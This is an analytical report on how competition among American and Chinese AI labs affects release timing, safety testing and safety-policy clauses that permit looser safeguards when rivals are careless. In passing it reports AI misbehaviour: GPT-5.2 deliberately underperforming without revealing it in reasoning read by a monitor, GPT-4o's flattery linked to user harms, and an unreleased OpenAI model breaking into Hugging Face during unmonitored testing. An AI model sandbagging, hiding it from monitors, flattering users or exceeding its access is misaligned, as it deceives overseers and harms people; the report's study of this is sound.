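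That week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes the researcher Braden Hancock's objection that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Amodei argued that distillation could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. A lab that believes this has some reason to delay releasing its best models, because each release gives imitators new material.

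### Safety work after K3

The best argument that K3 could weaken safety work is about models a lab has finished but is holding back. In the spring, Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public right away because of the model's hacking ability. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, by mtslive, asks how a lab should act if it expects anyone to have the same capability two months later. A six-month delay would then protect the public for only two months. That is a reason to shorten the wait after testing, but a weaker reason to shorten the tests, because a lab has to know what its model can do before it can help anyone prepare.

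Moonshot also gained time by avoiding checks. thezvi reports that it did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review, and that early users found no safeguards against misuse in biology. An American lab that waits for the review loses a month relative to Moonshot. A lab with a lead of three to six months can accept that delay once or twice, but it will be more tempted to skip the review as its lead shrinks.

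The public responses don't show American labs giving in to that temptation. Amodei asked for more testing. An OpenAI spokesperson wanted a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models "quickly", which is a request for faster official tests, not for their removal. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that on 28 July, Anthropic and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. The outside testers who complained that month about short access didn't blame any particular competitor.

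OpenAI's behaviour in September is stronger evidence than any of these statements. It cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, even though K3 had shown how close Moonshot was. On 23 October, Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). OpenAI had accepted a delay when a Chinese lab could overtake one of its released models, at least on that measure.

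## Gemini 3, OpenAI's code red and clustered release dates

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after Altman declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3. Some employees had asked to hold the model back, but executives refused, nine months before OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's executives later discussed the code red on the record, so it clearly happened and was a response to Gemini 3, but it is less certain whether it changed GPT-5.2's launch date.

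### The memo

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the model soon passed OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Altman sent the code red memo on Monday 1 December. The Information first reported it, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited its own sources, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

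Altman delayed work on advertising, shopping features and AI agents to free staff and computing power. The delay was costly because OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping for revenue, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). Altman also wanted to pause the video generator Sora for eight weeks, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). None of these accounts describes OpenAI moving people or chips away from safety testing.

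One instruction in the memo does bear on safety. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a 2025 post by the blogger Jonathan Low, reproduces more of the *Journal*'s article, in which Altman's first priority is "better use of user signals". Altman meant training ChatGPT on which answers people prefer, and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on these signals, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. GPT-4o became so flattering that families have sued OpenAI over users' delusions and suicides. OpenAI says it has since limited the influence of this feedback. But a lab can run every safety test on schedule and still take more risk in training because a rival has overtaken it in a popularity ranking.

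Altman played down the alarm two weeks later. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, an interview with Kantrowitz, he called code reds "relatively low stakes" and said Gemini 3 had so far done less damage than OpenAI had feared. He also said OpenAI had declared one over DeepSeek earlier in 2025. He expected one or two a year, according to Okemwa's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*. Kahn and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude as another earlier cause. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives used the phrase again in 2026 for Anthropic's rise, which led them to focus on business customers. OpenAI has therefore declared code reds over at least two American rivals and one Chinese one.

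### Whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward

In early December, 9to5Mac wrote that the code red would reportedly bring the next ChatGPT upgrade sooner than expected. It cited The Verge, whose sources described GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3 and said its release was planned for 9 December. OpenAI released the model on 11 December. According to the *Journal*, some employees had asked to delay the release so they could improve the model, but executives overruled them.

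OpenAI denied that it was responding to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Executives also told reporters that OpenAI had worked on GPT-5.2 for "many months" and was developing several releases at once (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

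A company can spend many months on a model and still launch it two weeks early. OpenAI's better argument is that selected customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", and Kahn infers from this that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. But OpenAI may still have finished it after Gemini 3 appeared, because "several weeks" could mean three, and three weeks before the launch was 20 November, two days after Google's release.

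The Information described two upcoming OpenAI models. One was a reasoning model that Altman said beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The other was code-named Garlic, and the reporters guessed it might arrive by early 2026. Kahn and colleagues identify GPT-5.2 as Garlic. If they are right, it came sooner than the reporters expected, but that doesn't show that OpenAI released it ahead of its own schedule.

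Google's release of Gemini 3 probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 days or a few weeks earlier than planned. Nobody has published the original date, so the exact difference is unknown.

### Testing before the launch

The employees who wanted a delay wanted a better model. The *Journal* doesn't report that any of them asked for more safety testing.

OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on launch day. The card covers tests ranging from bias and self-harm to hacking and biology, and OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards it had already applied to GPT-5. OpenAI based its conclusions about cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on the final versions of the model, which avoids one of the complaints about o3. It also measured deception in samples of real ChatGPT traffic from before the launch. The two outside testers were Irregular, which tested the model's hacking ability,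 and Apollo Research, which judged the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. The card doesn't mention METR, which had evaluated GPT-5, but labs don't use every outside tester for every update.

The card gives no start date, end date or duration for any of this work, so it can't confirm or refute a claim that OpenAI rushed the tests. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a detailed review, found no major safety concerns, although one of its sections is titled "Rush Job".

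OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 with a known weakness. The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, was worse than GPT-5.1 Instant at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI traced some of the failures to faulty grading, accepted that others were real, and said it would investigate them for future updates. More time might have allowed a fix, but there is no evidence that OpenAI launched without one because of Google.

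In April 2026, OpenAI added results on whether a second AI model could detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.2's reasoning. On average, this was somewhat harder than with GPT-5. In some cases GPT-5.2 deliberately underperformed and its reasoning gave no sign of it. These results would have been useful before the December launch, but one of the two test suites comes from a 2026 paper, so OpenAI may not have had it ready by then.

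### Famous coincidences and a published calendar

GPT-5.2 was the last of five prominent releases in 30 days. The first was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 12 November, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.2. V3.2 came out on 1 December, the day of Altman's memo. Accounts of the memo attribute the code red to Google, though the dates alone might suggest that DeepSeek caused it.

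American labs have often launched on the same day or on consecutive days. The table lists some of the best-known cases, and its last column compares them with a release calendar that Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski compiled for *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of share prices.

| Date | Launches | In the calendar? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4; Anthropic's Claude | No; too early |
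| 15 February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; a preview of OpenAI's Sora | No; too early |
| 13 and 14 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o; Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | Both |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | Neither |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | Only Claude |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6; Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | No; too late |

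The calendar runs from March 2024 to March 2026. Its main list has 29 releases, 25 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and four from DeepSeek. A second list covers other developers, including xAI and the remaining Chinese labs. The calendar mainly covers flagship models, so it omits some of the launches involved in well-known coincidences of release dates.

The calendar has a large advantage over the table because nobody chose its entries for coinciding. Its 25 American releases form 227 pairs of models from different labs. If the dates were random, about two of those pairs would fall within three days of each other, and about one within a single day. Two pairs did fall within three days, GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-4.5, and only the first was within one day. American labs' flagship launches therefore coincided about as often as they would by chance.

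### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose a lab launches on a given date and its rivals make 30 notable releases a year, at random. "Within three days" means a window of seven days: the launch day and three days on either side. On average, 30 × 7/365 = 0.58 rival releases fall in that window. For random, independent events, the probability of none is exp(−0.58), so the probability of at least one is

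1 − exp(−30 × 7/365) ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

The figure falls with fewer rival releases or a narrower window.

| Rival releases per year | Same day | Within one day | Within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| 20 | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| 30 | 8% | 22% | 44% |

The odds above are for a single launch. If a lab launches five models in a year and its rivals launch 30, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the five will fall within three days of a rival's launch, and about a one-in-three chance that at least one will fall on the same day.

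Real launches aren't random, and they cluster partly for reasons unrelated to racing. Labs avoid weekends, which raises the chance of a same-day release from 8% to about 11%, assuming 30 releases a year. They also prepare for the same conference seasons and try to finish before the same holidays.

But a lab may react to a rival without their release dates forming a cluster. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, outside all of these windows, yet the evidence that Google influenced its release is much better than the evidence of a reaction in most same-day launches. A lab may also postpone a launch to avoid competing for attention. When two models appear together, the dates don't show which lab was reacting, or whether either knew the other's plans. Borri and colleagues found that the shares most sensitive to AI use began to outperform before major releases, which suggests that news of a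 release sometimes gets out early, when rival labs could hear it too.

### Better evidence than a shared date

A launch that moves after a rival's announcement is much stronger evidence of racing than clustered release dates, and the best proof would be internal schedules from before and after the announcement. OpenAI reportedly changed its plan for GPT-5.2, but the plan itself is not public. Leaked schedules can also show that a lab was not reacting to a rival, if it had set the date months earlier.

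Launches minutes apart are harder to explain as chance. If labs spread 30 releases evenly over about 2,000 working hours a year, the chance that one would fall within 15 minutes of a given launch is under 1%. That chance would be higher if labs tend to publish at the same hour of the morning, so close timing still needs support from other evidence.

ForkLog reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to release Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at the same time on the same day in February 2026, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. If the account is right, Anthropic changed its launch time because of a domestic rival. The labs were competing for the first headline, and 15 minutes is too short to lose much testing. Changing the release date to match a rival's could have affected safety work, but ForkLog doesn't explain how the labs came to choose the same date.

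### American and Chinese releases on the same footing

American labs release notable models more often than Chinese ones, so an American launch is more likely to coincide with another American launch even if every lab ignores its rivals. The next table allows for this by using the calendar's counts to estimate how often an OpenAI launch would fall within three days of another developer's by chance. The wider count adds the second list, which includes xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and other American developers, and Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese ones.

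| Releases counted, over two years | American rivals' releases | Chance of a match | Chinese releases | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main list only | 16 | 14% | 4 | 4% |
| Both lists | 28 | 24% | 21 | 18% |

On the main list, American rivals are almost four times as likely to produce a coincidence as DeepSeek, the only Chinese lab included. The difference is small when both lists are used, because other Chinese labs released 17 notable models in the period. By choosing which Chinese models count as competition, an analyst could make OpenAI look mainly concerned with domestic rivals or about equally concerned with domestic and foreign rivals.

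OpenAI has nine launches on the main list. Two fell within three days of an American rival's launch, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance. None fell within three days of a DeepSeek release, compared with an expected 0.3 or so. Both results are close to chance, and nine launches are too few to detect a tendency to time launches around rivals' releases unless it is very strong.

The same caution applies to clusters in China. The calendar lists four releases by Chinese labs between 12 and 16 February 2026, but Lunar New Year began on the 17th, which gave the labs the same reason to hurry.

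## Safety policies that let a lab loosen safeguards when a rival does

A lab can respond to a rival by requiring fewer safeguards, even if it doesn't change any release date. OpenAI gave itself permission to do this in April 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it made most of that promise depend on what its competitors do. Neither company's safety framework limits these terms to foreign rivals.

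### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. Staff use the framework to track three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic training to create a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

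The exception applies when another "frontier AI model developer" develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then change the safeguards it requires in the same area, so a rival's careless biology model would not excuse weaker protection against hacking. It must also meet three conditions:

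- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, its 2025 term for catastrophes.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to loosen safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the rival's model is dangerous or that the policy's conditions are met.

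In an ordinary launch review, the advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other companies have already deployed when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to this step. It promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, which might show how much a rival's model affected the decision.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between judging a model against a fixed historical standard and judging how much risk it adds to what already exists. A fixed standard is consistent, but it can handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. OpenAI uses both approaches. It measures a model's biological abilities against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can change the safeguards OpenAI requires but can't make a dangerous model count as harmless.

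### Whether OpenAI has used the exception

Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under the exception and has not announced one, which is fairly good evidence that it hasn't made one. A rival's influence on an ordinary review would be harder to see.

Kimi K3 may have given OpenAI an opportunity to loosen its safeguards in July 2026. OpenAI had first treated one of its own models as High in cybersecurity that February, and K3 was probably only a few months behind the American frontier. K3 may therefore have reached OpenAI's High level, although this is only an inference from the lag. K3's safeguards did little in the government tests, so they may not have been comparable to OpenAI's.

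OpenAI tightened its safeguards that summer. *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, in cybersecurity, and justified its release by describing stronger protections, without citing any rival. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could hardly have used K3 to justify weaker safeguards on Astra, which was far more capable than K3, but it could have tried to relax safeguards on its older models.

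According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because OpenAI does not monitor everything it runs. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A competitor without such safeguards avoids both the extra computing and the interruptions, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to use the exception.

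In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Instead it classified Astra under the existing definitions, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September 2026 it was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI didn't mention the exception for careless rivals when it announced the rewrite in August, so it is unclear whether the exception will remain.

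### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes slightly softer wording, in which the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training.

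Anthropic's promise had exceptions from the beginning. In the 2023 text, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. The October 2024 version added a broader exception, similar to one OpenAI adopted six months later. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, but it would have to acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to act.

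Anthropic also relaxed other parts of the policy before 2026, for reasons unrelated to rivals. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company extended the permitted interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months of model improvements to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the thieves its current security standard had to stop, arguing that they added little to the risks in question.

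Anthropic's safety policy, as rewritten on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that this is a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

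Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a less hypothetical account when he told *TIME* that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in *Anthropic drops safety pledge*, 2026). Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to *Business Insider*, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. None of these explanations identifies a competitor or mentions China. Anthropic's closest competitors were American, but saying that Kaplan meant only them would be a guess.

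### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or would help double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors are close but all can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* omits these conditions and summarises the new policy as a promise to match industry standards.

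Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, but it doesn't commit to doing so. By late 2026, its American rivals OpenAI and Google were too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead, which made the first promise hard to trigger. A careless Chinese lab could cancel the second promise even if every American lab were careful, but only if it would "soon" have a highly capable model. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", so it is unclear whether a lab four to seven months behind would count.

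Anthropic's policy is stricter about disclosure than about delay. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

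thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all labs' safety promises worthless. He asks why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives a similar reason but sets out no comparable procedure. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one lab's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That statement sets no test for a rival's safeguards and doesn't commit Google to announcing a change. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,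 a commentary, finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have lowered a safeguard because of a competitor, but outsiders might not notice if one did.

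| Policy | Rivals that count | Who decides | Disclosure | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any frontier developer without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | The change, and evidence that OpenAI is still more protective | None announced |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Any competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Chief executive and policy officer; also board and trust if the argument about rivals is important | Comparison with competitors and its role in the decision | Situation "has not yet arisen" |
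| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "All relevant organizations" | Google, mainly on internal judgement | None specified in its statement about other developers | None known |

### The same release from an American and a Chinese lab

Suppose another American lab launches a closed model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the model's filters don't work. OpenAI could test the model as a customer and, if it confirmed the danger, consider using its exception. But the other lab might fix its filters within days, which would remove OpenAI's reason for lowering its own safeguards. OpenAI has not committed to restoring them if that happens.

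If a Chinese lab published the weights of an equally capable model, OpenAI's exception would apply in the same way, because it does not depend on the developer's nationality. In practice, OpenAI could cite the release more easily, because it could download the model and examine it thoroughly, and nobody could recall the weights. Almost any working filter would also keep OpenAI "more protective" than a lab with none. Because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, a neutral rule is more likely to let OpenAI relax its safeguards permanently after a Chinese release than after an American one.

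Under its plan, Anthropic would respond the same way to a careless American lab and a careless Chinese lab. It says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against known biological weapons, including filters and access controls, whatever its competitors do. Its promises would depend on a rival's conduct only if the model were also "highly capable".

Anthropic does treat American and Chinese labs differently when it comes to theft. It recommends that the industry protect highly capable models from theft by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. If American labs joined such a regime and Chinese labs did not, the Chinese labs would be a reason for stricter security.

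Google DeepMind's statement about other organisations covers both releases equally, but gives no indication of what the company would do after either.

### Whether the clauses make safety worse

Critics can argue that these clauses make a race to the bottom official. Each lab judges only its own addition to a danger that someone else created. If a careless release causes a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and one more lab dropping its safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points, that lab's managers might decide that the increase isn't meaningful. If ten labs made the same decision and the risks added up, the danger would double to 4%. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the careless developer wouldn't prevent this, since all ten labs could meet it by being slightly more protective.

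Defenders of these policies reply that if attackers can get the same help from another model, a safeguard protects nobody and mainly inconveniences honest users, who may move to the less careful competitor. This argument is reasonable when the unprotected model is as capable as the protected one and available to everyone. When the rival is months behind, safeguards on the stronger model still keep attackers from getting help that the weaker one can't give. A trailing Chinese lab's release could justify looser protection on an American lab's older models, but not on its newest. An American rival is more likely to have an equally capable model, but it can also fix or withdraw that model.

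The defence also applies only to misuse by outsiders. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in 2026, while OpenAI wasn't monitoring it. An unsafe release by Google or Moonshot would not have made that break-in less likely or less harmful, so it would not have justified containing OpenAI's model less carefully.

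## Competition among Chinese labs

Chinese labs measure their models against American ones, but they compete mainly with one another for customers at home, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. This rivalry was clearest in the price war of May 2024, when companies responded to one another's price cuts within days and sometimes hours. No Chinese lab is known to have shortened a safety test because of a rival, but these labs have published so little about their testing that outsiders would probably not know if one had.

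### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model, on 6 May 2024. It charged developers 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens to use the model on its servers. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million tokens for one of its Ernie 4.0 models, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

Two design choices made V2 cheap to run. A language model keeps a working record of the text so far in memory as it writes, and DeepSeek shrank this record to 5% to 13% of the usual size. DeepSeek also used a mixture of experts, which saved computing power. These figures come from ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

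Zhipu (now Z.ai) cut the price of an entry-level model five days after V2 appeared. On 15 May, ByteDance priced its flagship, Doubao Pro, slightly below V2. Alibaba undercut ByteDance on 21 May, and Baidu made two of its lighter models free four hours later. Tencent and iFlytek, which is best known for speech recognition, joined the price cuts on 22 May. Tencent's prices in the table are converted from the per-thousand-token figures in Futu's *Tencent's big deal*.

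| Date, 2024 | Model | Input price before | Input price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 1 |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | New price list | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Not reported | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | 8 | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Standard | 10 | 4.5 |
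| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Pro | 100 | 30 |

*Prices in yuan per million tokens.*

ByteDance advertised Doubao Pro as 99.3% cheaper. According to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024), the figure compares its price with that of an Alibaba model that cost 120 yuan, not with ByteDance's own earlier price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, considered ByteDance the first company to truly follow DeepSeek in cutting prices, because Zhipu had discounted only a basic product and kept its better models expensive.

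The cuts also covered fewer products than the headlines suggested. *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (Wang and Wang, 2024), an analysis of the price war from a think tank under China's industry ministry, found that companies had not cut prices for their high-performance and specialised models. Zhipu still charged 100 yuan for GLM-4. The companies didn't reduce their fees for customising or hosting a model either.

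### Why companies sold at or below cost

Liang said DeepSeek charged slightly more than its costs. He hadn't expected larger companies to match the price, because he thought their costs were much higher and they would lose money. That was a competitor's estimate, and ByteDance's cloud division said mixture of experts and other techniques had made Doubao cheaper to run.

Zhipu's audited accounts are better evidence that selling tokens made little money. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's legal name, gives its cloud business a gross margin of 3.3% for 2024. Zhipu kept 1.6 million yuan of that business's 48.5 million in revenue after direct costs such as computing, and it spent 2.2 billion yuan on research that year. Its margin was 66% on models that customers ran on their own machines.

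The largest companies could afford such prices because they expected to earn money from cloud services, meaning rented servers, storage and databases. KrASIA describes their models as a "storefront" for these services. Alibaba's cloud revenue had grown by only 3% in its latest quarter, and the company had promised investors a return to double-digit growth. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) adds that state telecom companies were becoming serious competitors in the same market. KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?* valued the whole Chinese market for access to models at only 500 to 600 million yuan in 2025, while Alibaba Cloud alone had earned more than 80 billion yuan the year before.

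Companies also had trouble charging more than their competitors for similar models. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Zheng (*Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, 2024) that when one internet company cut prices, the others had to follow or fall behind. Wang and Wang write that companies also wanted to collect conversations with users as training data. Start-ups without a cloud business had less to gain from cutting prices. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI kept its newest model at 20 yuan, and Lee said price wars hurt everyone involved.

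The Chinese price cuts are strong evidence of domestic competition, because the announcements have public dates and the companies compared their prices with one another's. American companies had also set an example. OpenAI had cut its prices four times since the start of 2023 and sold GPT-4o at half the price of its predecessor. But that example doesn't explain why Baidu reacted to Alibaba in an afternoon.

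None of these accounts describes a company dropping a safety test. A price war can leave less money for safety work, especially at a start-up with a margin like Zhipu's. It doesn't shorten testing the way an early launch does, because a company can cut prices without releasing a new model.

### Holiday launches and spending on users

Price cuts continued into 2025. By then, Chinese labs were also launching models close together before Lunar New Year, largely because most of the country stops work for at least a week during the holiday. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, 20 January 2025, and ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro two days later. In 2026, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba all released major models in the week before the holiday.

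Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and advertised it as better than DeepSeek's V3. A company with no competitor in mind would have had little reason to choose a day when most of its business customers were away. Alibaba must have been training the model before DeepSeek's R1 attracted wide attention, so DeepSeek probably influenced the date of the announcement more than the model's development.

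The companies also spent money to attract users. For the 2026 holiday, Alibaba budgeted 3 billion yuan for promotions in its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion yuan for its chatbot Yuanbao, and Baidu 500 million yuan. The previous September, during Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou, ByteDance had covered the city's airport and a main railway station with advertisements. The advertisements put ByteDance's share of the public cloud market for large models at 46.4%. Alibaba replied that such figures showed only a small part of the market, because many customers ran its open-weight models on their own servers.

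### Two stock listings in one week

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising $552 million according to Stockopedia, and MiniMax followed a day later. MiniMax's shares rose 109% on their first day, Turing Post reported. Both companies needed the money because in 2025 Zhipu spent more than four times its revenue on research, and MiniMax had an adjusted loss of $251 million on revenue of $79 million (MiniMax, 2026). Stockopedia attributes both companies' losses partly to "Darwinian price wars against deep-pocketed giants".

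By June, both companies were also preparing to list on the mainland. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) attributes the plans to the rising cost of competing in computing power, model training and expansion abroad. Because investors can compare the two similar companies every day, each has a reason to release something impressive first. There is no public evidence, however, that either company timed a model release to suit its listing.

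Zhipu was raising its prices by then. In February, it raised the price of its subscription for programmers by 30%, and by March it was charging 83% more for access to its models than at the end of 2025. It told shareholders that the market was moving away from a "blind price war". Zhipu had an incentive to say this, but its cloud margin had risen to 18.9% in 2025. It also reported a shortage of computing power since February, which would push prices up even if its rivals were competing as aggressively as before.

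Chinese competitors also sell one another's products. Zhipu says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent integrated its GLM-5 model within 24 hours of release. A cloud company without the best model can still earn money by hosting the competitor's model that beat its own.

### Official criticism

Wang and Wang warned in 2024 that the price war could drive start-ups out of the market and so reduce innovation. They wanted the government to steer companies from competing on price to competing on technology. That would not necessarily slow the labs down, since competing on technology gives them more reason to release new models quickly.

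Senior officials later criticised wasteful competition in AI as part of a wider campaign against what Chinese commentators call "involution", in which companies exhaust themselves without getting ahead. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. The following month, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to avoid disorderly competition in AI. Both seemed more concerned with duplicated investment than with the price of tokens or the time labs spend on testing.

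### Whom founders name as rivals

In 2024, Liang described American labs as a standard to reach. He estimated that China's best developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each half as efficient. He said China could not remain a follower forever, and that OpenAI was "not a god" and might not always lead. He was dismissive about the price war, saying that DeepSeek had "accidentally" become a catfish (a newcomer that stirs up a market) and that he didn't much care about ByteDance's response.

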